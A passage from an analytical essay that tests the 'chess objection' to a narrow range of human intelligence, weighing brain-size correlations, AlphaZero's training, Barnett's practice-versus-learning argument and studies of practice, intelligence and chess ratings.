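where *b* is the correlation between brain size and intelligence, and *c* is the correlation between intelligence and chess skill. The sevens cancel only because a doubled brain and the human range in chess both happen to span about seven standard deviations. Dividing 2,000 by this gain gives the number of doublings, which is simply 1/(*b* × *c*).

Newer research suggests lower values for both. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies covering more than 26,000 people in total and found a correlation of .24 between brain volume and IQ. Repeating the analysis with many other defensible choices of data and method mostly gave values in the mid-.20s, with extremes of .10 and .37. Studies of chess players also happen to put the correlation between cognitive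 ability and chess skill at .24.

A study of brain scans from 13,600 people gives a still lower value for brain size. Brain volume accounted for 2.1% of the variation in scores on a reasoning test (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). The square root of .021 gives a correlation of about .145. A single test measures intelligence less well than a full set of tests, so the true correlation with intelligence may be higher.

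| Brain size and intelligence (*b*) | Intelligence and chess skill (*c*) | Elo points per doubling | Doublings for 2,000 points | Years, at 18 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .33 | .50 | 333 | 6 | 9 |
| .24 | .50 | 240 | 8 | 12.5 |
| .33 | .24 | 160 | 12.5 | 19 |
| .24 | .24 | 115 | 17 | 26 |
| .145 | .24 | 70 | 29 | 43 |

If both correlations are .24, crossing the human range takes 26 years instead of ten. If we use the lowest value for brain size, a doubling improves brains no more than it improved chess programs.

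Grace's figure for chess programs, 30 to 60 points per doubling, also makes the contrast too large. It comes from engines that had already passed the best humans, where each doubling adds fewer points, and from adding machines, which helps less than making one machine faster. Belle's 77 points per doubling is a better guide to the human range. The comparison is then 115 points for the brain against 77 for chess programs, rather than 300 against 30 to 60. An AI that scaled like a brain would cross the range in about two thirds of the time, which is still decades.

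The evidence is better for her wider point, that the gain per doubling depends on the algorithm, than for the brain calculation. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that DeepMind's AlphaZero gained more Elo points from extra thinking time than Stockfish did. Both programs played chess, so the rules of the game do not determine the return on computing power.

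### Why a correlation may not show what a bigger brain would do

The correlation between brain size and IQ describes differences between people, and it could be very different from the effect of enlarging a brain, which Grace's calculation requires. For example, good nutrition in childhood might make a brain larger and also make it work better in other ways. People with large brains would then score higher on average, even if the extra volume did nothing.

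Two comparisons suggest that brain volume alone has little effect on intelligence. Men have larger brains than women on average but do no better on IQ tests, and people with megalencephaly, a condition that enlarges the brain, typically score below average. The psychologist Jakob Pietschnig, quoted in Medical Xpress, concluded that the brain's structure appears to matter more than its size. Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues had earlier warned, in *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (2015), against treating differences in brain size as a direct proxy for differences in intelligence.

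The calculation also extends the correlation far beyond the range of human brain sizes. Alexander cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. The largest was 1.43 times the size of the smallest, or about half a doubling. Nobody knows whether a brain seven standard deviations above average would follow the trend, because no healthy people have such brains.

The estimate could also be too low. Brain volume may be a poor measure of how much computing a brain does, in which case the correlation understates the benefit of more computing. Engineers who doubled an AI's hardware could redesign its software to use the extra capacity, whereas a person with an unusually large brain has much the same brain design as everyone else. Grace describes the correlations as "problematic but nevertheless suggestive", and leaves open whether human intelligence scales better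 than existing algorithms.

### Calendar time or training time

AlphaZero crossed the human range in less than four hours. Its neural network takes a chess position and estimates the likely result of the game and the probability that each legal move is the right one. The network began with random settings, and DeepMind gave the program the rules of chess but no human games. AlphaZero then played against itself, using the network to search ahead and choose its moves. Training adjusted the network to predict the results of those games better and to give higher probabilities to the moves that ranked highest in the search.

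After four hours of training, AlphaZero was outperforming the 2016 version of Stockfish, which was already much stronger than the best humans. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialized chips to generate the games. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on one chip. The training time depends on how many chips someone is willing to buy, so, like the 49 years, it is not a fixed property of chess.

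Chess programs took 49 years of calendar time to cross the human range, from the first program at beginner level to the first that beat every human. If we instead measure training time, from the start of a single training run to the point at which the system passed the best human, the crossing took less than four hours.

Calendar time is the natural measure of how long society would have to adapt. The weak versions of AlphaZero that existed for an hour or two in 2017 were of no use to anyone. Counting only AlphaZero's few hours of training also leaves out the decades of research before it. Its search method had transformed computer Go in 2006, its network built on DeepMind's earlier Go programs, and nobody in 1957 could have built the chips. Chess programs had already been superhuman for eleven years when it started training.

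However, the time chess programs took to cross the human range may mostly reflect how long people take to find a good method. The old programs depended on chess knowledge that human experts wrote and refined over decades. AlphaZero learned its own and used it to search selectively, examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. A reader of Alexander's essay similarly argued that the early programs improved slowly because they ran an "exponentially inefficient algorithm", while strong human players use judgement to ignore most moves. If that is right, progress took decades partly because of how people built chess programs. Someone would need to show this to reject premise 3 of the chess objection.

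The method also worked on other games. DeepMind trained separate copies of AlphaZero on shogi and Go, using the same algorithm and almost the same settings. The shogi copy overtook a champion program in less than two hours. The Go copy took eight hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing system could be both general and strong. Once researchers have such a method, the decades they spent on one game are a poor guide to how long the next one will take.

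The number of years programs took to cross the human range also depends on when people started writing them. If nobody had written a chess program before 2017, AlphaZero would have been the first program both to reach beginner level and to beat every human. The crossing would then have taken less than four hours, with the same human range and the same rules. It took 49 years partly because people started in the 1950s, when computers could barely play.

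This makes the order of events important for forecasts about AI in general. If developers release many weak systems before they find a method that learns quickly, people will get decades of warning, as they did in chess and Go. But if the first system to reach the village idiot's level on some task does so partway through a training run, it may pass Einstein's level before anyone has tested it. Chess has had both kinds of crossing, but we can't infer from its history how often a fast learner will arrive before the slow ones.

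AlphaZero's training run also bears on what the 2,000 points measure. The network started out playing at random and gained more than the whole human range through training, without any change to its structure.

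## The reply that chess ratings measure practice, not intelligence

Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) points out that people, like AlphaZero, get better the longer they train. If practice can take one network through the whole range of human skill, it might also explain most of the gap between a beginner and Magnus Carlsen. Their ratings would then be weak evidence of their intelligence. Matthew Barnett made this argument against AI Impacts in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*.

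### Competence and learning ability

Barnett thinks the debate about the human range stems partly from confusing competence with learning ability. He imagines joining a graduate mathematics course without having taken the earlier courses. He would struggle with basic concepts while the other students learned new material, and he would seem much less able than them, even though the main difference would be that they had taken the earlier courses.

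His evidence that learning abilities are similar is informal. He observes that people follow lectures at about the same pace and read at about the same speed, and retain less when they try to go faster. He adds that it is surprisingly hard to find a better route to expertise than long, focused practice. But two students can follow the same lecture and remember very different amounts, so these observations are weak evidence about how much people learn.

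Barnett proposes comparing Carlsen with chess experts who have practised as much as Carlsen has. He expects a lot of variation among them, but far less than between Carlsen and Barnett himself. Chess programs improved by an average of 43 points a year, so they would take about 48 years to cross the 2,082 points between a beginner and Carlsen's peak. If everyone with as much practice as Carlsen were at least a grandmaster, rated 2,500, the range would be 382 points, or nine years. But grandmasters are people for whom practice worked. If some people practise as much and never get past 2,000, the range is 882 points, or a little over 20 years.

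Barnett credits the distinction to Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) objected to the usual definitions of superintelligence. In the 1960s, I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity, and Bostrom's definition is similar. Both definitions concern competence, but people call a child intelligent for learning well and an expert intelligent for what the expert can already do.

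Drexler imagines an expert who can no longer form long-term memories. She learns nothing new but still solves hard problems, and people would recognize her as intelligent. Such cases are rare among humans but standard in software, where a released version of an AI system can stay fixed while people use it. Drexler had already separated "general learning and universal competence" in his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*. His main concern was control. He argued that a highly capable system need not keep learning, and that one that stays fixed is easier to predict. Barnett applied the distinction to the debate about the range of human intelligence.

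*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns. If two systems start with the same knowledge and have the same experience, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. By this definition, we can't infer a player's intelligence from a chess rating without knowing how much the player has practised. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion of Chollet's paper, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything we intuitively mean by the word. Drexler's example of an expert who forms no new memories is a good reason for that doubt.

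### Do people learn at similar rates?

Barnett gives two versions of his hypothesis. One is that people with the same background knowledge and motivation learn new tasks at roughly equal rates. The other is that most people could learn everything the best people can learn, if they tried. Either could be true without the other. People might all improve at the same pace but stop at different levels, or they might all be able to reach the top but take anywhere from five to fifty years to get there.

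The claim about equal rates is false if people who start with the same knowledge and care equally about a task improve at very different speeds. Educational software provides a partial test because it records every attempt at every exercise. *The "Astonishing Regularity" Revisited* (Lee, Lichand and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which the psychologist Ken Koedinger and colleagues analysed 27 such datasets. Students varied substantially in what they knew at the start but learned at remarkably similar rates. *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”* (Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali) reports the same result in another large and diverse sample.

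*Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, a study of chemistry students, shows how the method works. A statistical model estimates each student's starting level and learning rate, which is the gain in the log-odds of a correct answer per practice attempt. The middle half of the students started at 54% to 69% correct, and their learning curves were nearly parallel. Elo ratings also use a log-odds scale. If chess worked the same way, two people who practised equally would gain about the same number of rating points, wherever they started.

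There are several reasons to doubt that it does:

- Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, objects that the rates in the 2023 study are less similar than its language suggests. The method also assumes that students learn nothing from the instruction before the exercises. A student who grasps most of a topic from the explanation then seems to have started with more knowledge, rather than to have learned faster.
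- Lee and colleagues examine how far the estimates depend on the number of practice attempts. With few attempts per student, models of this kind tend to pull individual estimates towards the average, which makes students look more alike.
- Koedinger told Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner* that all the data came from systems that create favourable conditions, such as immediate feedback. A chess player who has just lost must often work out which of forty moves was the mistake.

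Other studies find larger differences. *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages* followed 36 people through ten sessions of Python lessons. The fastest learner progressed two and a half times as quickly as the slowest. Faster learners also wrote more accurate programs afterwards, with a correlation of .79. AI Impacts states that some people have to work ten times harder than others to pass their high school classes.

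Differences in learning speed may also depend on the kind of learning. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* found that nobody was consistently better than others at picking up sequences of movements without conscious effort, although the same people differed reliably in working memory and processing speed. *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) describes how its writer learns musical instruments and video games quickly but has hardly improved at drawing despite trying. The essay attributes low skill to slow learning. If that is generally right, separating competence from learning ability does not make the differences between people smaller.

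More than a year after publishing the essay, Barnett dropped the claim that learning rates are roughly equal. He called them "still highly unequal", but less unequal than people's performance on tasks they have already learned. Another participant in the discussion guessed the opposite, that expert plumbers are all about equally good and the bright ones become experts sooner. Barnett replied that plumbing may have a low ceiling, whereas chess and Go have high ones.

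The Python study gives mixed support to this weaker claim, because whether learning speed varied less than performance depends on the test. Learning speed varied by a factor of 2.5. Scores on a test of knowledge about the language varied by a factor of two, from 46% to 92%, but accuracy in writing programs ranged from 1% to 92%.

### Could most people learn what the best have learned?

Barnett's other version would be false if people who had good teaching and tried hard for many years still remained far below the best players. As illustrations, he says that a mouse could not learn chess however hard it tried, and that no human could learn "90-dimensional chess", though a superintelligence might. He suggests that, between these limits, people could all learn the same things even though they differ in what they have learned.

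"Learn chess" can mean learning the rules or learning to play well. Almost every human can learn the rules and a mouse can't, but this doesn't explain the gap between ratings of 800 and 2,882, since everyone in that range knows the rules. Explaining the gap by practice requires the far stronger claim that most people could learn to play about as well as Carlsen, which the comparison with the mouse doesn't support.

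Barnett has a better argument from the history of reading. He quotes Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, who estimates that about 15% of western Europeans could read 400 years ago. A literate person at the time might have guessed that 20 or 30% of people were capable of learning, which would have been far too low. People who now think that few could master calculus may be making the same mistake. A reader objected that on stricter definitions of literacy, 20 or 30% may be about right even today. The example shows that people underestimate how many can reach a basic standard, but it isn't evidence that many could reach the highest one. Barnett says his main argument does not depend on his optimism about how many people can learn.

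The narrow-range claim requires comparing people with something outside the human range, and neither version does this. Even a tenfold difference in learning speed among people would be small if chimpanzees were a thousand times slower. In an online discussion of the claim, one participant cited a 1960s experiment in which subjects had to learn to pick the odd one out in a set of objects. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138.

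The children needed 622 more trials than the best humans, and the monkeys needed 710 more than the children. But the ratio between the children and the best humans was larger, at 5.5 to 1, compared with 1.9 to 1 between the monkeys and the children. Barnett's reply doesn't explain this result away, because the experiment measured learning rather than competence. However, the slowest humans were small children, so much of the gap may come from age, and a simple puzzle that monkeys can solve is a poor test of what makes human learning different.

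### Pre-training and fine-tuning

A reader's comment under Grace's 2015 essay restates the argument in terms of neural networks. Developers first pre-train a language model to predict text of all kinds, which gives it general ability. They can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a particular task. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model far better at answering questions about British history. General models might need 20 years of progress to match it without fine-tuning. But the gap doesn't measure the range of general ability, because both versions of the model had the same pre-training.

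In chess, the human range compares people who differ in both respects:

| | No chess training | Years of chess training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary general ability | Beginner, about 800 | Unknown |
| Exceptional general ability | Unknown | Carlsen, 2,882 |

If *R* stands for the rating of a player with a given general ability and amount of training, the whole gap splits into two parts:

*R*(exceptional, trained) − *R*(ordinary, untrained) = [*R*(exceptional, trained) − *R*(ordinary, trained)] + [*R*(ordinary, trained) − *R*(ordinary, untrained)]

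The first bracketed term is the effect of general ability among trained players, and the other is the effect of training on an ordinary person. The chess objection attributes the whole sum to general ability. The commenter's fairer test is to vary the quality of pre-training, keep fine-tuning constant, and see how quickly AI then crosses the human range.

The range of scores may depend on how much training everyone is given. The commenter suggests no chess training, which is workable for language models because their general training includes some chess. But people who had never seen a chessboard would all score zero, so the range would be zero whatever their intelligence. A range would appear after a month of lessons, and after twenty years it might be wider or narrower.

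General ability and specialized training may also partly replace each other. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess and text models without the data for particular skills, such as responding to check. As the models improved on the rest of their data, they acquired much of the missing skill, and then needed only a small fraction of the usual data to learn it properly. General progress here means progress on other data from the same source, which is narrower than general intelligence. But if people learn in a similar way, someone with more general ability gets more from each hour of practice, and there is no single answer to how much of Carlsen's lead comes from practice.

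The commenter also suspects that people choose competitive games like chess because training helps so much, which would make the range in chess unusually wide.

### Einstein's training and the programs' built-in knowledge

If practice makes Carlsen a poor marker of the top of human intelligence, it makes Einstein a poor one as well, because Einstein had studied physics for years and the village idiot had not. Yudkowsky's own account of Einstein supports this. In *Einstein's Superpowers* (2008), he suspects that other brilliant people have "no innate defect of brilliance" that keeps them from becoming Einstein, and that they instead fail to choose an important problem, or to find a new approach and work on it for years. He accepts, though, that not everyone has the potential to be Einstein.

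This does not undermine the diagram in *My Childhood Role Model* as a claim about brain design, because Einstein's education did not give him a different kind of brain, but it does weaken the diagram as a forecast. A machine with a mind as good as Einstein's would still have to learn physics before it could produce anything like relativity. To predict when AI will do such work, we need to know both how hard such a mind is to design and how long it takes to train.

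A reader of *Einstein's Superpowers* suggested that Einstein may have been smart enough to choose the right problem and to see the value of persisting. Intelligence may also affect how much people practise chess, since children who improve quickly have more reason to keep practising. If so, comparing only people with equal practice would hide part of the effect of intelligence.

The comparison with neural networks also fits the old chess programs badly. A human beginner has no training, but those programs used experts' knowledge of chess from early on. They were specialized for chess throughout their 49-year climb from a rating of 800 to above 2,882, so Barnett's point about practice can't explain why the climb took so long.

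But the programs' progress did not measure general intelligence either, because they could only play chess. Chollet warns that with unlimited built-in knowledge or experience, a system can become highly skilled with almost no ability to generalize. Classic chess programs are a clear example. If machines can cross the whole human range of chess skill without any general intelligence, the time they took is a poor guide to how long general intelligence takes to build. The objection therefore strengthens Barnett's conclusion, though it corrects his account of the machines.

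### Effects and copies

AI's effects on work, science and war depend on its competence, however it acquired it. A hospital that buys a program to read scans, for example, cares whether it reads them correctly, not how many scans it needed to learn from. Barnett's own example shows that a system can be highly competent even if it learns inefficiently. He writes that AlphaGo needed a hundred million games to reach the level of Lee Sedol, who had played about 50,000 in his life. AlphaGo beat Lee even though, by that measure, it learned 2,000 times less efficiently.

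This objection succeeds for a forecast about one skill. Grace wanted to know how long AI would be useful but limited, and an employer who needs champion-level chess must wait until a program can play at that level. The history of chess ratings is direct evidence about such waits. Barnett answers that progress in AI is mostly about which tasks computers can learn and how quickly. A system that learned any job as fast as AlphaZero learned board games would become competent at many jobs within a short time. So competence is the right thing to track if developers keep building a separate program for each task, but if they build general learners, the speed of learning determines how soon AI becomes competent.

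Machines can also share what they have learned. If Carlsen practised three hours a day from the age of five until his peak at 23, he spent almost 20,000 hours, and anyone else who wants to play as well must do their own practice. Drexler writes that humans pass on knowledge through "instruction, study", while an AI system needs only a "download". He adds that machines can pool the experience of many copies running at once. If developers make a million copies of a trained system, each copy's share of the training cost is a millionth of the total.

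Practice is therefore a much smaller obstacle for machines as a group than for people. Most people are beginners at most things because they have only one lifetime to train in, whereas developers have little reason to release copies that haven't finished training. A new skill could therefore spread among machines very suddenly, but copying would not make the first skilled system arrive any sooner. People could copy chess programs from the beginning, and the best program still took 49 years to cross the human range.

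### How much the ratings should change anyone's mind

If Barnett is right that practice produces most of the gap between a beginner and Carlsen, we should expect a gap of about 2,000 points whether people's intelligence varies a little or a lot. Bayes' rule gives the effect of such evidence on the odds that the narrow-range claim is true:

new odds = old odds × P(wide range in chess, if intelligence is narrow) / P(wide range in chess, if intelligence is wide)

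If both probabilities are 95%, the ratio is 1, and someone who gave the narrow-range claim a 30% chance before looking at chess should still give it 30% afterwards. Barnett's reply refutes premise 4 of the chess objection, the step from a wide range in chess to a wide range in intelligence. This removes the objection's evidence against the claim but adds no evidence for it. Evidence for the claim would have to come from measurements of learning ability, and the results from students, programmers and monkeys do not agree well enough to settle the question.

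If general intelligence also makes a large difference among people who have practised equally, a wide range in chess ratings is somewhat less likely when intelligence spans a narrow range. If that likelihood is 80% instead of 95%, the ratio is 0.84, and the probability that intelligence spans a narrow range falls from 30% to about 27%. How far it should fall depends on how strongly intelligence predicts chess ratings once practice is taken into account.

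## What studies of chess players show about practice and intelligence

Among chess players, intelligence predicts skill weakly and practice predicts it better. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found a correlation of .24 between chess skill and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Fluid reasoning therefore explains about 6% of the variation in skill (.24 squared). Short-term memory, mental speed and general knowledge each explain about as much.

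The correlation varies with the players and the test:

| Test and players | Correlation with chess skill |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning, everyone | .24 |
| Fluid reasoning, under 18 | .32 |
| Fluid reasoning, adults | .11 |
| Fluid reasoning, unranked players | .32 |
| Fluid reasoning, ranked players | .14 |
| Numerical ability | .35 |
| Verbal ability | .19 |
| Visuospatial ability | .13 |
| Full IQ test | .10 |

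Visuospatial ability's correlation with chess skill was among the weakest, even though players have to picture positions several moves ahead. For adults, the data on fluid reasoning are compatible with no relationship with chess skill.

The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that experts acquire skills that let them get around the limits of their general abilities. The lower correlations for adults and ranked players fit this view, but they may have another cause. All the adults in these samples were ranked players, while most of the young people were not. The studies also measured ranked players' skill by their ratings, but almost always gave unranked players a chess test. Solving chess problems against the clock is rather like taking an intelligence test, which could raise the correlation for unranked players. We therefore can't tell whether the lower correlations are due to age, skill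 or the type of test.

The correlation between chess skill and full IQ test scores is based on only six results. It is .10 with all six, but rises to .24 without one from *Does Chess Need Intelligence?*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet. The researchers tested 57 children from chess clubs at four schools in Oxfordshire. Practice had the most influence on skill, but intelligence still explained some of the differences after they accounted for practice. Among the 23 strongest children, however, the more intelligent ones tended to be worse at chess, with a correlation of −.51, and had also practised less.

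Selection can produce this kind of reversal. A child can get into a strong group through intelligence, practice or both. The less intelligent children in the group must have practised a lot, while some of the more intelligent ones got in with less practice. Intelligence then seems useless or even harmful within the group, although it helped children get in.

### How long it takes to become a master

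Players who reach master level differ greatly in how much practice they need. Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, surveyed 104 Argentinian players, from weak amateurs to grandmasters, about their practice alone and with others. Among those who became masters, the fastest needed 3,016 hours and the slowest 23,608, almost eight times as many. At three hours a day, the fastest would have taken less than three years and the slowest more than 21.

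Players of higher rank had practised more on average. *The Cognitive Psychology of Chess* reports that international masters in the survey had spent an average of 27,929 hours on chess, and unrated players 8,303. Yet the average unrated player had already practised more than twice as long as the fastest master needed to reach that level. The factor of eight also leaves out people who practised for many years and never became masters. In *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) give a correlation of .42 between practice and rating for 90 of the players, so practice explained 18% of the variance in their ratings.

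Magnus Carlsen seems to have been a fast learner. In an interview that Gobet and Campitelli quote, Carlsen said he learned the moves at five or six but hardly played until he was eight, which is later than Barnett assumed. He became a grandmaster at 13. Even if he had practised three hours every day from his eighth birthday, he would have practised only about 5,800 hours by then. The FIDE masters in the Argentinian survey, who hold a lower title, reported an average of 19,618 hours.

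Starting age is also linked to success. About a quarter of the players who started by the age of 12 became international masters or grandmasters, compared with 2% of those who started later. Early starters have more years to practise, but Gobet and Campitelli still found an advantage after allowing for total hours, though an earlier survey by Neil Charness and colleagues did not. Children who start early may also be keener or have parents who play, so the advantage need not come from age itself.

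### The dispute over deliberate practice

In 1993 Ericsson and two colleagues proposed that differences in deliberate practice, meaning effortful training designed to improve performance, largely account for differences between experts. Other psychologists have tested this by comparing chess players' ratings with their reported hours of practice. In *Facing facts about deliberate practice*, Hambrick, Altmann and colleagues (2014) conclude that practice explains about a third of the differences in chess performance, after correcting for measurement error.

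The correction is important because errors in either measure hide part of the relationship between them. Hambrick's group found an average correlation of .49 in six studies of chess players, which means that practice explained 24% of the differences in measured skill. To estimate the share without errors, one divides by the reliability of each measure, a number that would be 1 if there were no errors:

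corrected share = *r*² / (reliability of practice × reliability of rating)

They assumed a reliability of .80 for reported practice. With a reliability of .90 for ratings, the corrected share is .24/(.80 × .90), or 33%, close to their figure of 34%.

Ericsson and Harwell (2019) reach a much higher figure in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*. They reanalysed a collection of 88 studies of music, games, sports and other fields, keeping only those that met their criteria for practice and performance. Practice explained 29% of the differences in performance before correction for measurement error and 61% after it, though these figures aren't specific to chess. This correction requires the reliabilities of the practice and performance measures to multiply to about .48, well below the .72 in the chess calculation. With .72, the corrected share would be only 40%.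 Much of the disagreement is therefore about how accurately the studies measure practice and skill.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as deliberate practice. Ericsson (2020), in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, lists five criteria:

- The task has a clear goal that the learner understands.
- The learner can do it alone.
- The learner gets immediate feedback that shows what to change.
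- The learner can repeat the same or similar tasks.
- A teacher designs the practice for that learner and guides it.

Chess players who study alone usually don't meet the last criterion, so Ericsson calls their training "purposeful practice" instead. Hambrick and colleagues object that Ericsson has changed his standards. In an earlier comment on the 88 studies, he rejected 87 of them, including a study of chess players by Charness and colleagues that he had once called the "most compelling and detailed evidence" for the importance of designed training.

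*The Impact of Domain-Specific Experience on Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Nye and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed Charness's data on 377 players. Its model explained 63% of the differences in players' highest ratings, and Ericsson cites it as evidence that practice explains more than half. But the model also includes tournament play, lessons, starting age and the number of chess books a player owns. Hours of serious study had a correlation of .58 with peak rating, which corresponds to 34% of the differences. The number of books had the same correlation, and people may buy chess books because they are already good at chess. Ericsson's theory had also predicted that players who had received more lessons would gain more from study, but they did not.

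These percentages measure how much of the difference between players practice explains, not how much practice improves any one player. Hambrick and colleagues make this distinction. If everyone in a chess club had practised for exactly 5,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even if it had raised every member's rating by 1,000 points. Practice can also change one person a great deal. A student in one of Ericsson's early experiments went from remembering seven random digits to 79 after more than 200 hours of training. So practice could produce most of the gap between a beginner and a champion while explaining only a third of the differences among established players, all of whom have practised a good deal.

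### Do brighter players gain more from practice?

Vaci et al. (2019), in *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development*, studied how intelligence and practice together affect skill over a career. They followed the ratings of 90 Austrian tournament players, aged 10 to 77, from 1994 to 2016. The players took intelligence tests in 2003 or 2004, and the researchers measured practice by the number of tournament games each player played per year.

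With the same amount of practice, more intelligent players improved faster, reached a higher peak and kept more of their skill in old age. Roland Grabner, one of the researchers, told the University of Graz that players with high numerical intelligence seem better at calculating moves. Intelligence and practice together explained about 47% of the differences in ratings. Accounts of the paper differ on how much each explains alone. Hess, in *Chess Player Study Shows Intelligence Alone Isn't Enough to Become a Master*, gives 34% for practice and 5% for intelligence, while a later preprint gives 17% for each.

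If the result is right, it contradicts the idea that everyone learns at similar rates, and it means that differences between people grow as they practise. If two beginners start with the same rating and one gains 80 points a year while the other gains 100, they will be 20 points apart after one year and 200 apart after ten. The studies of educational software that found nearly equal learning rates covered short exercises rather than careers lasting decades.

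The statistician Bruno Wiesend disputes the result. Wiesend (2022), in *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?*, makes three main criticisms:

- The players took the intelligence tests only once, but the analysis treats their scores as constant for 22 years. Fluid reasoning usually declines during adulthood.
- The researchers recruited players by offering them information about their own intelligence and personality. Strong players who expected a high score may have been more likely to volunteer, which would exaggerate the correlation.
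- The analysis treats about 20 observations of each player as if they came from 20 different people. This makes the results look more certain than they are.

Wiesend tested the last point by running the analysis on 90 players from the German federation's records. Those who played more games had higher ratings, as in the original study. But when he fitted a separate curve for each player, playing more games made a moderate difference in youth and none in adulthood. Wiesend concludes that good players choose to play more, rather than becoming good by playing more.

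His criticism about repeated observations is sound, but his test doesn't show that the original conclusion is false. The German records contain no intelligence scores, so he couldn't check whether brighter players gain more from practice. Fitting a separate curve for each player can also hide a real effect of practice, because if someone improves by playing 60 games every year, her curve already includes that improvement. The finding of Vaci and colleagues is therefore plausible, but it needs to be tested in a larger study that measures intelligence more than once.

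### Players with ten years of experience

Barnett proposed comparing equally practised players. The closest available data come from *Playing off the curve* (Gaschler, Progscha and colleagues, 2014), which followed 1,383 German players through at least ten years of tournaments. The 173 who played their first tournaments between the ages of six and nine had an average rating of about 811 at the start and 1,705 in their tenth year.

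After ten years of play, the ratings of those who started young had a standard deviation of 308 points, compared with 389 for all 124,000 players in the German records. The spread was therefore only about a fifth narrower, a much smaller reduction than Barnett's argument suggests. However, the comparison doesn't fully control for practice. The children played an average of 360 games over the ten years, but some played far more than others, and the records don't include private study.

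Players also improved at different times. A substantial number made little progress for several years and then improved a lot, whereas theories of learning predict that gains are largest at the start and then shrink. The number of games these players played did not fully explain the pattern.

### Evidence from online chess

Chess websites record every game, so researchers who use their data don't have to rely on players' memories. *Learning in online chess increases with more time spent thinking* (Schut, Russek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,873 players on Lichess, each of whom had played hundreds or thousands of games. Players who thought longer before moving improved more over time, as did those who met a wider variety of openings. If these habits cause the improvement, two people can play the same number of games and learn different amounts for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

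Meireles, Mendes-Neves and Mendes-Moreira, in *Practice Structure Predicts Skill Growth in Online Chess*, used about a million Lichess games to distinguish fast learners from other players. Given one player of each kind, their model would pick out the fast learner 78% of the time. One of the best predictors was how quickly players reached a winning position in games they won. But this is partly a measure of skill, so it doesn't tell us much about why some players learned quickly. The sample was also highly selected. The researchers narrowed almost 500,000 users to about 820 by choosing very active players, taking a random sample and removing those with incomplete data.

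The largest dataset covers puzzles rather than games. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes 3.1 million Chess.com users who attempted 1.5 billion puzzles in a year, an average of about 490 each. Users who attempted more puzzles were generally more skilled. Practice may have made them better, but people who are good at puzzles may also enjoy them more and do more of them. None of these three studies tested players' intelligence, so they can't show how much the benefit of practice depends on intelligence.

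### Dividing the 2,000 points

The correlation between intelligence and chess skill gives a rough estimate of how far apart the least and most intelligent people would be in chess:

expected rating gap = correlation × standard deviation of ratings × ability gap in standard deviations

If ratings have a standard deviation of 300 points, a correlation of .24 means that one standard deviation of ability corresponds to 72 points. The range from an IQ of 55 to one of 145 spans six standard deviations and includes all but about one person in 370. It corresponds to about 430 points, a little over a fifth of the 2,000 points between a beginner and a champion.

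| Correlation | Points per standard deviation of ability | Points for six | Share of 2,000 | Years at 43 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .11 (fluid reasoning, adults) | 33 | 198 | 10% | 5 |
| .24 (fluid reasoning, everyone) | 72 | 432 | 22% | 10 |
| .35 (numerical ability) | 105 | 630 | 32% | 15 |

The last column uses chess programs' average rate of improvement across the human range. If chess reflects general intelligence only to this extent, programs would have taken five to 15 years, instead of almost 50, to cross the part of the range relevant to the narrow-range claim.

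The rating difference predicted by a gap in ability depends as much on the standard deviation of ratings as on the correlation. Elo's system assumes a standard deviation of 200 points, according to *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology* (Vaci and Bilalić, 2016), while the figure in the German records is 389. With 200 points and a correlation of .24, a gap of six standard deviations in ability predicts a rating difference of 288 points. With 389 points and a correlation of .35, it predicts 817.

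Ability can explain only 6% of the differences in skill and yet account for 22% of the range because the two percentages measure different things. The 22% comes from the estimate of 430 points, which compares people at opposite ends of the range of intelligence. A beginner and a champion need not be that far apart in intelligence. They differ by 2,000 points, or 6.7 standard deviations of chess skill, but with a correlation of .24, we should expect them to differ by only 1.6 standard deviations of ability. That difference accounts for about 115 points, or 6% of the gap. The figure of 430 is more relevant to the narrow-range claim, which is about the least and most intelligent people rather than the worst and best chess players.

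We can also estimate how practice and ability might add up to Carlsen's rating. The German children who started between six and nine gained about 890 points in ten years. In Charness's data, players who had done ten times as much serious study were rated about 300 points higher on average. If Carlsen is three standard deviations above the average player in ability, that would add about 220 points, given a correlation of .24 between ability and rating and the children's standard deviation of 308 rating points.

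| Source of the gap between 811 and 2,882 | Points |
|---|---|
| Ten years of tournament play from childhood | 890 |
| Ten times as much serious study | 300 |
| Three standard deviations of ability | 220 |
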